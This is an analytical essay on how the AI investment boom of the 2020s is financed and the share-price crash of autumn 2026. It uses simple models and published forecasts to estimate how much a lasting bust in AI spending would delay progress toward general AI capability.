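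The largest source of revenue for Nvidia and TSMC has shifted from gaming and smartphones to data centres and high-performance computing. In the financial year that ended in January 2017, Nvidia got 59% of its revenue from gaming and 12% from data centres. By the year that ended in January 2026, data centres accounted for about 90%. At TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, smartphones fell from 49% of revenue in 2019 to 29% in 2025, while high-performance computing rose from 30% to 58%. That category includes processors for ordinary servers and personal computers, so it overstates AI's share. TSMC put specialised AI chips alone at just under a fifth of its 2025 revenue.

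An AI bust would slow some kinds of chip progress much more than others. Phone and computer makers would keep paying for smaller transistors, though TSMC might build its next factories more slowly. Nvidia's new AI designs and the fast memory they use depend almost entirely on AI customers, and much of the recent improvement in AI computing has come from such designs.

During the earlier AI winters, researchers could wait for computers to get cheaper without worrying that their own loss of funding would slow that progress. Suppose a bust now cut the annual improvement in computing per dollar from 1.5-fold to 1.3-fold. After ten years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $725 million instead of about $170 million. Far fewer organisations could afford the higher price, though a stall lasting several decades would still be unlikely.

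### Hanson's forecast of another bust

In December 2016 the economist Robin Hanson predicted in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* that the excitement over neural networks would end as earlier AI booms had. He compared the new methods to an invention that improves only the very largest pipes. It would make for impressive demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes is in small ones. He had heard that most firms that thought they wanted advanced AI really needed simple statistics and tidier data. He wrote that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it rested on hopes of remaking the world economy within two decades.

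Hanson also said what he would expect to see if he was wrong. The industry would be growing enormously, with an "awe-inspiring rate of success", large new revenues from a wide range of uses and much higher share prices. Share prices clearly did rise. Nvidia was worth less than $60 billion when he wrote and more than $5 trillion in October 2025. Its shares fell in the autumn of 2026, but the fall was small compared with that rise, and spending on AI didn't collapse.

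Hanson described the AI of 2016 fairly accurately, but AI has since changed. A reader who commented on *This AI boom will also bust*, a LessWrong discussion of his post, asked whether more general methods might replace the new ones and need less supervision and less data. Language models do need less supervision, because they learn from ordinary text that nobody has to label, but they need vastly more data. Because one developer pays for the training and millions of customers share the result, a small firm can use a language model without collecting any data of its own, so the invention also works on what Hanson called small pipes.

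Hanson's scepticism about jobs has held up better. He was responding to a 2013 estimate that 47% of US employment was at risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, machines have replaced far fewer than half of American workers. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that human-level AI is probably at least a century away, and that the current boom doesn't look different from previous ones. That comparison was reasonable when neural networks had few paying uses. It is much less convincing now that AI has hundreds of millions of users and has proved a famous conjecture, neither of which expert systems achieved. But his test also required large new revenues, and investors in late 2026 were still arguing about whether AI's revenues would ever justify companies' spending.

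## How the present boom is financed, and the 2026 crash in AI shares

Most spending on AI comes from companies that already make large profits from something else. The big five hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud data centres, are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the University of Chicago's Booth business school, the big hyperscalers' capital spending (spending on long-lived assets, here chiefly data centres and chips) was about $380 billion in 2025. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) gives projections for the big five of nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

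Taken literally, those projections mean spending will roughly double in 2026, rise by a quarter in 2027 and then stop growing. Flat spending would slow AI progress even without a bust.

### From profits to debt

Until 2024 the hyperscalers paid for most of this out of the cash their businesses generated, but they no longer can. Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after running costs and capital spending, turned negative in 2026 for most US hyperscalers, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) finding reported in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Alphabet's fell further below zero in the third quarter, though Microsoft's stayed positive.

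The hyperscalers have borrowed to fill the gap. They sold an average of $28 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, about $120 billion in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026. They now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). In February 2026 Alphabet sold a 100-year bond, the first from a technology company in decades, according to the Spanish business school IESE. Meta announced in October that it would raise $95 billion by selling new shares.

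Much of what the hyperscalers have promised to pay doesn't appear in their accounts as debt. A hyperscaler can sign a long contract to use a data centre that another company will build and own. The owner borrows against the promised payments, and under US accounting rules the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease until it starts using the building. Meta has a similar arrangement for its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the joint venture behind it, so the debt stays off Meta's books.

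The ECB estimated that eight companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026. The US Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports both figures and compares the arrangements to the vehicles that Citigroup kept off its books before 2008. Citigroup had to take back $49 billion of assets in December 2007. If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects debt to appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets more gradually than it did on Citigroup's, and their credit ratings to worsen.

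AI developers depend on customers and investors. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That figure combines subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use, so it describes the current rate of sales, not a year's takings. OpenAI had expected nearly 20% more. It was also trying to raise $20 billion, down from an initial target of $30 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic is in better shape by one important measure, cash flow, which turned positive in the first half of 2026, according to the documents for its share listing.

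The weakest borrowers are the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. They have more debt for their size than the hyperscalers and make less profit.

### One dollar through a circular deal

Chip makers and cloud companies also finance their own customers. Suppose Nvidia buys $1 of new shares in an AI developer. The developer uses the dollar to rent chips from a neocloud, which spends, say, 60 cents of it on new Nvidia chips and the rest on electricity, buildings and interest. The neocloud reports $1 of revenue and Nvidia reports 60 cents, although nobody outside these three companies has bought anything. Nvidia also still owns the shares, which it can value at $1.

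If the developer has signed a five-year rental contract, the neocloud can then use it to borrow several more dollars from a bank and spend most of that on chips too. If a new investor pays a higher price for the developer's shares, the earlier investors can report a profit without selling anything. Alphabet and Amazon have both reported income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic.

This arrangement can be honest and even sensible. The chips are real, and the developer may use them to serve customers who pay much more than a dollar. Car makers lend money to car buyers for much the same reason. But a car buyer usually repays the loan from wages that don't depend on the car maker. An AI developer that can't find enough customers will stop renting chips, and the neocloud will then stop ordering them. Nvidia would lose sales just as its shares in the developer lost value, which the International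 Monetary Fund (IMF) calls "wrong-way risk".

The IMF's October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, estimate that the recipients got about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. Even if the recipients spent all of this money on keeping their promises, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors.

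Circular deals are also "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge", as the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, writes in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). Nvidia's sales, though a good measure of how many chips companies buy, are a poor guide to what the final users of AI will pay.

### The autumn of 2026

AI shares started falling earlier in Hong Kong than in New York. The Chinese developer MiniMax reached a value of nearly HK$420 billion (about $54 billion) in mid-March, and its rival Zhipu passed HK$1 trillion (about $130 billion) in late June. Shares in both were falling by 20 July, when TMTPost's *AI开始挤泡沫* (2026) described an industry whose bubble was deflating.

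American shares kept rising until 6 October, when the Nasdaq reached a record high. By then US interest rates had gone up, which made it harder for the neoclouds to raise money. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell about 12%, their largest one-day fall ever, as investors reacted to its negative cash flow and large spending plans.

The midterm elections on 3 November set off the next fall. The Democrats won back both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to restrict new data centres. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the next day that building in the United States was "going to be harder" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5%, leaving it 11.9% below its October record (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The chip maker AMD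 lost 17.3% in a day. Taiwan's main share index had its largest fall ever in points (The Irish Times, 2026, *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?*).

Later that month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a personal scandal. The company then reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, and on 19 November Anthropic listed its shares in the largest initial public offering in history. Investors kept selling, and the Nasdaq fell 10% that week, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. Its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, and Nvidia's shares fell 23%.

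Share prices jumped on 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, but investors were still nervous in early December. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell almost 8% after news that it would probably miss a deadline for filing its accounts. US regulators were already looking into possible accounting problems at the company. At about the same time, news came out that OpenAI had missed a sales target, and shares in CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's suppliers, fell 12%. Anthropic's shares rose 4% that day.

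*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026), a Wall Street Journal column of 22 November, compares how far several technology shares had fallen from their highs with how far they had fallen by the end of 2000.

| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
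| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The companies Mackintosh compared fell by an average of 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. But he only picked companies that existed in both years, which leaves out the internet start-ups that failed altogether and the AI companies that didn't exist in 2000. In 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was down 12% from its high, compared with almost 15% in 2000. The dot-com crash also wasn't over at the end of 2000. The recession that followed helped cause another deep sell-off in 2001, and Mackintosh doesn't know whether that will happen again.

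### Prices have fallen, but has spending?

The fall in share prices counts as a crash, but by early December there was little sign of the lasting fall in spending that would make it a bust.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, four of the big five, reported results in late October. None had cut its spending plans, and Microsoft said its capital spending would accelerate. After the elections, the analyst Dan Ives moved his forecast for the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027, but he still expected the technology companies to spend well over $1 trillion that year.

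The signs of caution have been smaller. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data centre projects run by Nebius and two other suppliers, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Nvidia said it would be "disciplined and selective" about financing its customers. That could matter more than it sounds, because a chip maker's weakest customers may stop ordering if it stops lending to them.

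It is too early to be sure that nobody is cutting back. Nvidia's latest results cover the three months to late October, before most of the crash. Companies have also signed contracts to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. These trillions in commitments make the hyperscalers more fragile but delay any fall in spending, so an executive who lost faith in AI in November would probably still be paying for data centres in 2027.

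AI systems kept improving while the shares fell. On 9 November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had made a big gain on the Remote Labor Index, and Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the last day of the Nasdaq's worst week. Developers had paid for the computing behind those results months earlier, so a bust that began in November would barely show in new models until well into 2027.

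### The case that this is a bubble

The best argument that AI is a bubble starts with the amount the new equipment has to earn. Suppose the owners of $800 billion of data centres and chips must recover the money over seven years, while paying investors 6.58% a year, the interest rate on the Hyperion bonds. The standard formula for a loan with equal yearly payments gives:

yearly payment = 800 × 0.0658 / (1 − 1.0658^−7) ≈ $146 billion

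The companies must have this much left each year after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, and it covers only their 2026 spending. If they also spend $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, the yearly payment rises to about $880 billion, more than 17 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. The true figure is lower, because buildings last longer than seven years and the hyperscalers use some of the equipment for businesses that have little to do with AI, but it would have to be much lower for AI revenue to cover it comfortably.

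Accounting rules also make the boom look more profitable than it is. When a hyperscaler buys $6 billion of chips, Nvidia reports $6 billion of revenue at once, but a hyperscaler that assumes the chips will last six years reports a cost of only $1 billion a year. Their combined profits therefore look excellent as long as purchases keep growing, but fall sharply when purchases stop, because the hyperscaler is still reporting the cost of chips it already bought. So high profits during a boom are weaker evidence against a bubble than they seem.

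Ruchir Sharma adds that the US government is propping up profits. By the accounting he uses, when a government spends more than it collects in taxes, someone else receives the difference. According to 虎嗅网's summary, he attributes more than half of American corporate profits to a deficit of over 6% of national output. An accounting identity can't prove what would happen if the deficit shrank, because investment and household saving would change too. But his argument is a reasonable warning that AI companies' customers may be less rich than they look.

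Gary Marcus argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that developers use such similar methods and data that none can keep a lead for long, so price wars wipe out their profits. He cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. If a rival can offer something nearly as good for much less a few months later, the developer has very little time to earn back what it spent.

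### The case that it is not

The best reply is that hyperscalers' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations, as the ECB accepts. The IMF notes that the companies at the centre of the industry have been profitable, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). Anthropic's positive cash flow suggests that a leading developer can cover its costs, at least for half a year. Computing capacity was also scarce for most of 2026, whereas the telecoms companies of 2001 had far more fibre than anyone needed.

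The boom's main spenders can also afford to lose money if their investments fail. Most hyperscalers have high credit ratings and large older businesses, and Chicago Booth says they are not in financial difficulty. In January the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, judged the risks to the wider economy moderate in *Financing the AI boom* (2026), though it said the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations.

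Slok (2026) argues that unusually patient investors are financing the boom. Much of the money comes from pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which don't have to repay depositors overnight and can wait 20 years for a data centre to pay for itself. This makes a sudden run on lenders less likely, but the investments could still be bad ones. A data centre's chips may last only seven to nine years, so a pension fund that matches a 20-year liability with a data centre is partly betting that someone will pay to replace them, probably more than once.

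People who defend AI shares can also explain much of the crash without mentioning AI's prospects. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, Nvidia had lost its chief executive, and voters had turned against data centres. Ives called the result a "panic driven sell-off" and advised against selling.

Both sides have a point because AI companies differ so much. A hyperscaler could write off a year's spending and survive, while a neocloud with one or two big customers might not survive losing one. Investors probably overpaid for many AI companies in early October. Nvidia's sales were still doubling when its shares fell by almost half, so either the October price was much too high or the November price was much too low. The earnings needed to justify the October price are years away. But an overpriced company can still have a real business, and spending could hold up for years after its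 shares fall.

### What could turn the crash into a bust

Higher interest rates are the most obvious trigger. The US government was paying nearly 5% to borrow for ten years in November, and Sharma thinks bond investors are likely to burst the bubble by demanding higher rates. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at any reasonable rate, which would stop good projects as well as poor ones. Higher rates alone would do less damage. In the calculation above, raising the rate from 6.58% to 9% lifts the yearly payment on $800 billion from $146 billion to $159 billion, or less than 9%, and a project that can't survive that increase was a poor one anyway. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November, so CoreWeave would probably have trouble borrowing long before Microsoft did. Vamvakidis and Wu add that governments have much less room than in the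 past to support the economy after a shock.

Political limits on data centres could reduce spending even if money and customers were plentiful. Ives expects companies to drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk. Some of this building would move abroad, an option Powell McCormick said every hyperscaler was considering. Economists at Oxford Economics think a nationwide pause is unlikely and expect state and local governments to have more influence. Limits would also make existing data centres more valuable, so they would probably slow the boom rather than bankrupt companies, except those that had borrowed against buildings they could no longer finish.

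Price competition could cause a bust even if AI became more useful. The ECB lists cheaper AI models among the threats to present valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Customers would gain from a price war and might use far more AI as a result, but developers would struggle to pay for the next generation of models, which costs more than the last. OpenAI's missed target may be an early sign of this. The Wall Street Journal attributed the miss to slowing demand from businesses and consumers, though a source told CNBC that OpenAI believed the broader trend was still strong.

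Models might also stop improving. Customers would then have less reason to pay for a new model, and investors would have little reason to finance one. A lender's panic, a building ban or a price war would leave researchers with methods that still worked but less money to use them. Here, progress would have stalled before the money ran out, and a recovery in funding might not restart it. Nothing in the results of November 2026 suggested that models were stalling.

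## How long a bust would delay progress

How much a bust would delay general cognitive capability depends on how long it lasts, how much it slows progress, and whether progress ever returns to its old pace. Simple arithmetic suggests that the last factor usually matters most.

Suppose a bust lasts D months and progress runs at the pace ratio r in the meantime. Researchers then achieve only what they would have achieved in rD months of the boom. If the old pace returns afterwards, arrival slips by:

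D − rD = D(1 − r)

A three-year bust at half pace therefore costs 18 months. If the old pace never returns, the delay depends on how far away the goal was. Work that would have taken N months takes N/r months, so arrival slips by:

N/r − N = N(1/r − 1)

At half pace, a goal that was ten years away becomes twenty years away. The table gives the delay in years for several cases.

| Case | Goal 3 years away | Goal 10 years away | Goal 30 years away |
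|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year bust at half pace | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Three-year bust at a third of the pace | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten-year bust at a third of the pace | 6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Permanent slowdown to half pace | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Permanent slowdown to a third of the pace | 6 | 20 | 60 |

The earlier estimate was that progress would continue at a third of its old pace if spending stayed flat and AI helped researchers no more than it did in 2025. Spending falls in a bust, so the pace could be lower still. But if the old pace returns as soon as the bust ends, the delay can't exceed the length of the bust, even if all progress stops during it, whereas the delay from a permanent slowdown has no such limit.

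Even a small chance of a permanent slowdown can account for most of the average delay. Suppose the goal is ten years away at the normal pace, and there is an 80% chance of a three-year bust and a 20% chance of a permanent slowdown, with progress at a third of that pace in either case. The bust would delay the goal by two years and the permanent slowdown by 20, so the average delay is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 years. The permanent slowdown contributes four of those years.

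A mild slowdown can also delay AI as much as a severe one if it lasts longer. Six years at 70% of the old pace would delay AI by 1.8 years, the same as two years at 10%. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager whom Croucher quotes, expects slower AI spending to "extend the cycle over a longer time period". That may suit investors, because it frees up cash, but it could still delay AI.

### Catching up and falling further behind

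The formula for a temporary bust assumes that researchers resume at the old pace from the point they had reached when the bust ended. They might progress faster for a while, because they would have accumulated untested ideas and would have better chips to test them on.

A model by the economist Li Gan gives an idea of how much catching up is possible. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a laboratory whose AI systems already do much of its research and which would reach its goal in 18 months at full speed. Its compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research. Now suppose the laboratory stops all research for the first 12 months but keeps receiving chips. When it resumes, it has four times the compute and works twice as fast as it would have at the start. With t as the finishing time in years, Gan's equations give:

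2^t = 2^1.5 + 1, so t ≈ 1.94

The laboratory finishes after about 23 months, so a 12-month halt delays it by only about five months. But Gan models a deliberate pause, in which research stops while new chips keep arriving. In a bust, researchers would mostly keep working while the supply of new chips shrank, so they would have much less stored-up compute to help them catch up.

Spending on each leading model has been growing about threefold a year. If a bust held it flat for three years, it would end up at about 1/27 of the level the old trend would have reached. Returning to threefold growth would not close that gap, so companies would have to raise their budgets faster than they did in the boom to catch up.

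A bust could also slow progress after it ends. When teams break up, some of their knowledge about running very large training runs is lost, as happened with the Moon programme's knowledge when its engineers dispersed. If rebuilding the teams took a year after funding returned, and progress stayed at a third of its old pace during that year, the delay would grow by eight months.

Worn-out chips would matter less at first. After years of 2.5-fold annual growth in computing capacity, chips more than seven years old would make up less than 0.2% of the total. Failures would start to matter only in a bust of five years or more, when chips from the last years of the boom began to wear out and nobody had bought enough replacements.

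### A forecast of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker have produced the most explicit forecast of how far slower growth in compute would set AI back. Their rule that halving compute growth halves the growth of AI's time horizon came up earlier, but the reasoning behind it shows where it could fail. In full, the two equations behind the rule are:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

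Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute for experiments. The constant λ measures how much more researchers learn from more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. From there, the argument runs as follows:

1. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E keeps growing steadily, A settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for that ratio at OpenAI, so algorithms improve almost as fast as compute grows.
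2. Effective compute therefore grows steadily whenever compute does.
3. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. That would be an odd coincidence unless F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.
4. If F is a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is a constant multiple of the growth rate of compute.

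A power law is plausible if a long task is a chain of independent steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task as n such steps, each of which the model gets wrong with probability ε. To succeed half the time, the model needs (1 − ε)^n = 0.5, which makes n about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the number of steps the model can manage, from about 69 to about 138. Error rates typically fall as a power law in compute, so the time horizon should rise as one.

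The steps in real tasks are not independent. If they were, a model's 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon, but the figures Huxiu reported for GPT-6 Astra differ by a factor of about ten. The evidence from the Llama and Qwen models is also weaker than it looks, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen horizons from scores on other tests and measured the Llama horizons directly but less carefully than METR usually does.

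Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at about its previous rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the growth rate for 2029 to 2030 would continue indefinitely.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
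| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50%, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

The harder milestones are delayed more because the slowdown in the forecast is permanent, so more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. The last row comes from a version in which each doubling of compute adds a little less than the one before. That version fits the Llama and Qwen results slightly better.

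The forecast includes a delay of several years even though OpenAI's projected spending never falls. A three-year collapse in spending would cause a shorter delay than that if the boom then resumed. The forecast leaves out any speed-up from AI doing its own research.

The forecast's dates are already outdated. In September 2026, Astra could complete week-long tasks about half the time, and a working month is about two doublings longer. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2027, before the slowdown in the forecast begins. At a third of that pace, it would reach them in the summer of 2028.

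The proportional rule also looks weaker because growth in the time horizon has sped up since 2024, and METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute explains the recent acceleration at Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) interprets Whitfill and colleagues' results to mean that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizon and compute for the rest. If flat spending slowed only the part due to compute, r would be 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.27, or about 0.61, instead of 0.27. A three-year bust would then delay progress by about 14 months instead of 26. Which figure is closer depends on how much researchers could keep improving algorithms without more experiments.

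### Compute already on order

A bust that began today would take a while to slow AI down. A reader commenting on Benjamin Todd's essay about a possible crash in AI shares argued that a crash would hurt AI much more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet, because AI progress depends so heavily on growing investment. The reader contrasted AI with the iPhone. Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a shortage of investors would hardly have mattered.

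Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he pointed out that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut spending now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. The reader found this convincing and decided that a spiral, in which less investment leads to weaker AI and so to even less investment, was less likely than it had seemed.

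Suppose the industry ends a boom year with 100 units of compute, 60 of which it bought that year. If it buys only 30 units the next year, its total still rises to 130. In practice the total would rise further, since each dollar buys more compute every year. The table is based on the assumptions that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and that no chips wear out.

| End of year | Boom continues | Spending flat | Spending halved | Spending cut by 90% |
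|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 190 | 145 | 109 |
| 2 | 625 | 325 | 213 | 123 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 528 | 314 | 143 |

Even with its spending cut in half, the industry would have three times as much compute after three years. But AI's fast progress has come with much faster growth in compute. Still, researchers would never have less compute than before the bust, and the table may be too pessimistic about the first year or two, since it assumes that spending falls at once.

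Spending would probably fall later than that, because large projects take years to finish. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large power plant takes two to three years. A new chip factory takes four to five years.

These long waits would also slow the recovery. If a chip maker cancelled a factory in 2028, its customers might not miss the chips until 2032 or 2033, perhaps long after investors had returned. So the lag mostly delays the slowdown without making it much smaller. It helps most if the bust is short, because suppliers with idle capacity could then make up some of the lost supply before anyone ran short.

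Todd has become less confident that spending would survive a crash. When he first wrote the essay, the largest companies were spending a much smaller share of their revenue on data centres and borrowing less to do it.

### Soon or much later

Many AI forecasters argue that general cognitive capability will come either soon or much later, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending for long. If the big five hyperscalers' $800 billion of capital spending in 2026 doubled every year, it would reach $12.8 trillion in 2030, roughly a tenth of world output. After that, compute could grow only about as fast as chips improve. So if AI hasn't reached general cognitive capability by about 2030, its progress will slow, and the wait could be long.

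The argument is about the hazard rate, the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of reaching the goal in each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 3% chance in each year after that, because compute is growing more slowly. The chance that it reaches the goal by the end of 2030 is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. By the end of 2040, the chance is about 52%, compared with 77% if the 10% rate had continued.

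Growth may not stop this abruptly. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current trends in compute, investment and energy can continue until 2030, and counts a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. In its work on lead times, Epoch AI expects growth to slow sooner and more gradually. It expects investors facing very large costs and uncertain returns to pay for perhaps ten times more compute, then wait to see what it earns before paying for the next tenfold increase. Each step takes about a year longer than the last. Epoch AI estimates that, even without a bust, this would delay the point when a single company first has a trillion dollars' worth of computing from about 2030 to about 2035.

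The argument also assumes that the chance of success depends on how fast compute is growing. That makes sense if AI improves by small steps, each taking more compute than the last. But if AI is missing one idea, the chance of finding it may depend on how many experiments researchers run each year. Researchers would still be running a huge number in 2031, even if that number had stopped growing. In that case, the yearly chance of success would level off at a high value instead of dropping.

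A bust just before 2030 would interrupt the last years of fast growth, and its effect would depend heavily on whether investors later funded the growth it interrupted. Suppose that without a bust, the compute for the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year until the end of 2030, then 1.5-fold a year once spending hits a ceiling. Spending on that run would grow 81-fold by the end of 2030, from about $500 million to about $40 billion. Suppose instead that a bust keeps spending flat from 2027 to 2029. Spending might then grow threefold a year until it reaches the same ceiling at the end of 2033, or it might stay flat permanently.

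| Compute the goal requires, compared with the end of 2026 | No bust | Three-year bust, then the boom resumes | Spending never grows again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2030 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 1,000 times | 2033 | 2033 | 2044 |
| 10,000 times | 2038 | 2038 | 2049 |

If the boom resumes, the bust delays a fairly near goal by about two years and a distant one hardly at all, because by the end of 2033 companies are spending the same amount on the same chips whether or not there was a bust. Algorithms would largely catch up too if their quality depends on compute for experiments, as in Whitfill and colleagues' equations. If the boom never resumes, an 81-fold increase in AI spending never happens, and better chips take almost 11 years to make up for it.

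A bust in the late 2020s would delay progress most if the present boom could otherwise have reached general cognitive capability and investors then refused to finance another one. They might well come back, because after three years of better chips the same training run would cost less than a third as much. But a quick return isn't certain, since the AI funding slump that began in the late 1980s lasted about two decades by Haigh's account.

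### What other people expect

Published opinions on how much a bust would delay progress range from slightly to very greatly, partly because people mean different things by a bust. In *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble*, written in the autumn of 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz gave about a 25% chance that the Nasdaq would drop by 20% within the next few years and stay down for six months. He thought most such falls would have little lasting effect, although one "would presumably slow down progress slightly".

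A reader objected that AI companies need to raise huge amounts of capital for data centres and for experts who write training data. A crisis could make investors refuse even sensible projects because they worry about how a responsible investor should act. Another reader replied that the American or Chinese government could pay instead. The first reader is probably right if a crash reduces spending on AI; otherwise Mowshowitz probably is.

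The same difference explains a more pessimistic answer in an online discussion, *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*. One participant wrote that a complete burst might mean "no more free money", and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive would then have to change "significantly", especially for people who expect it to come from larger models. Anton Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, pictures a milder case, a superficial bubble on top of a real phenomenon. If he is right, many weak companies could fail without much effect on the spending that drives progress.

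None of these writers says how many months a bust would delay progress, but one estimate of compute makes it possible to calculate the delay. Under this estimate, the leading models of 2031 will use 200 to 400 times as much compute as those available at the end of 2025, and a burst bubble would cut that figure to a third at worst. The reasoning is that at least one rich company, such as Google, would survive in decent shape. It could hire the failed companies' researchers and buy their half-finished data centres, and yearly revenue of $40 billion to $80 billion would pay for the computing.

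Making up a threefold shortfall in compute takes about nine months if compute is growing 4.5-fold a year, but about 2.7 years if growth has already slowed to 1.5-fold a year. The estimate therefore supports Mowshowitz's view if the boom resumes quickly and a gloomier one if it doesn't. It could also be too optimistic about the survivor, Google, because its owner, Alphabet, had negative free cash flow in 2026 and its shareholders would urge it to cut back.

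The person who started the discussion about a popped bubble raised a different possibility, that most of the money isn't going to the research that matters. They guess that about 99% of recent AI investment has gone into turning language models into products. They mention prominent researchers, including Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton, who have suggested that exploratory work is hard to pursue or fund. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments, which is evidence against the 99% figure, although many of those experiments were surely about improving existing products.

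If general cognitive capability needs an idea from outside the mainstream, a bust might delay it very little, because that kind of research gets little of the boom's money. But a researcher with a new idea would still need compute to test it at scale. The wait for general capability would also be long in this case, with or without a bust.

### If AI systems do most of the research

The estimates of delay so far are mostly based on the assumption that people do the research. If AI systems did it instead, the research could speed up as they improved, even with little new funding.

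Gan's model covers this case. It begins when AI has fully automated software engineering and ends when AI surpasses the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is more than general cognitive capability requires. Over that period, better AI models make research ten times as fast for the same amount of compute, and growth in compute speeds it up further.

Gan doesn't apply the model to a bust, but its equations can be used that way. At full speed the research takes 1.5 years, and its speed doubles each year because of growing compute alone. The total amount of work, measured in years at the starting level of compute, is:

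(2^1.5 − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 2.64

If the laboratory's compute never grew, the work would take about 32 months instead of 18. If spending were flat but chips still improved 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 25 months. In that case, the work would average about 0.7 times its 18-month pace, twice the earlier estimate of a third.

The higher figure depends on AI systems continuing to improve their own research when compute is scarce. Gan takes the numbers from forecasters' judgements rather than estimating them from data. If experiments limited progress more than they do in the model, r would be closer to a third.

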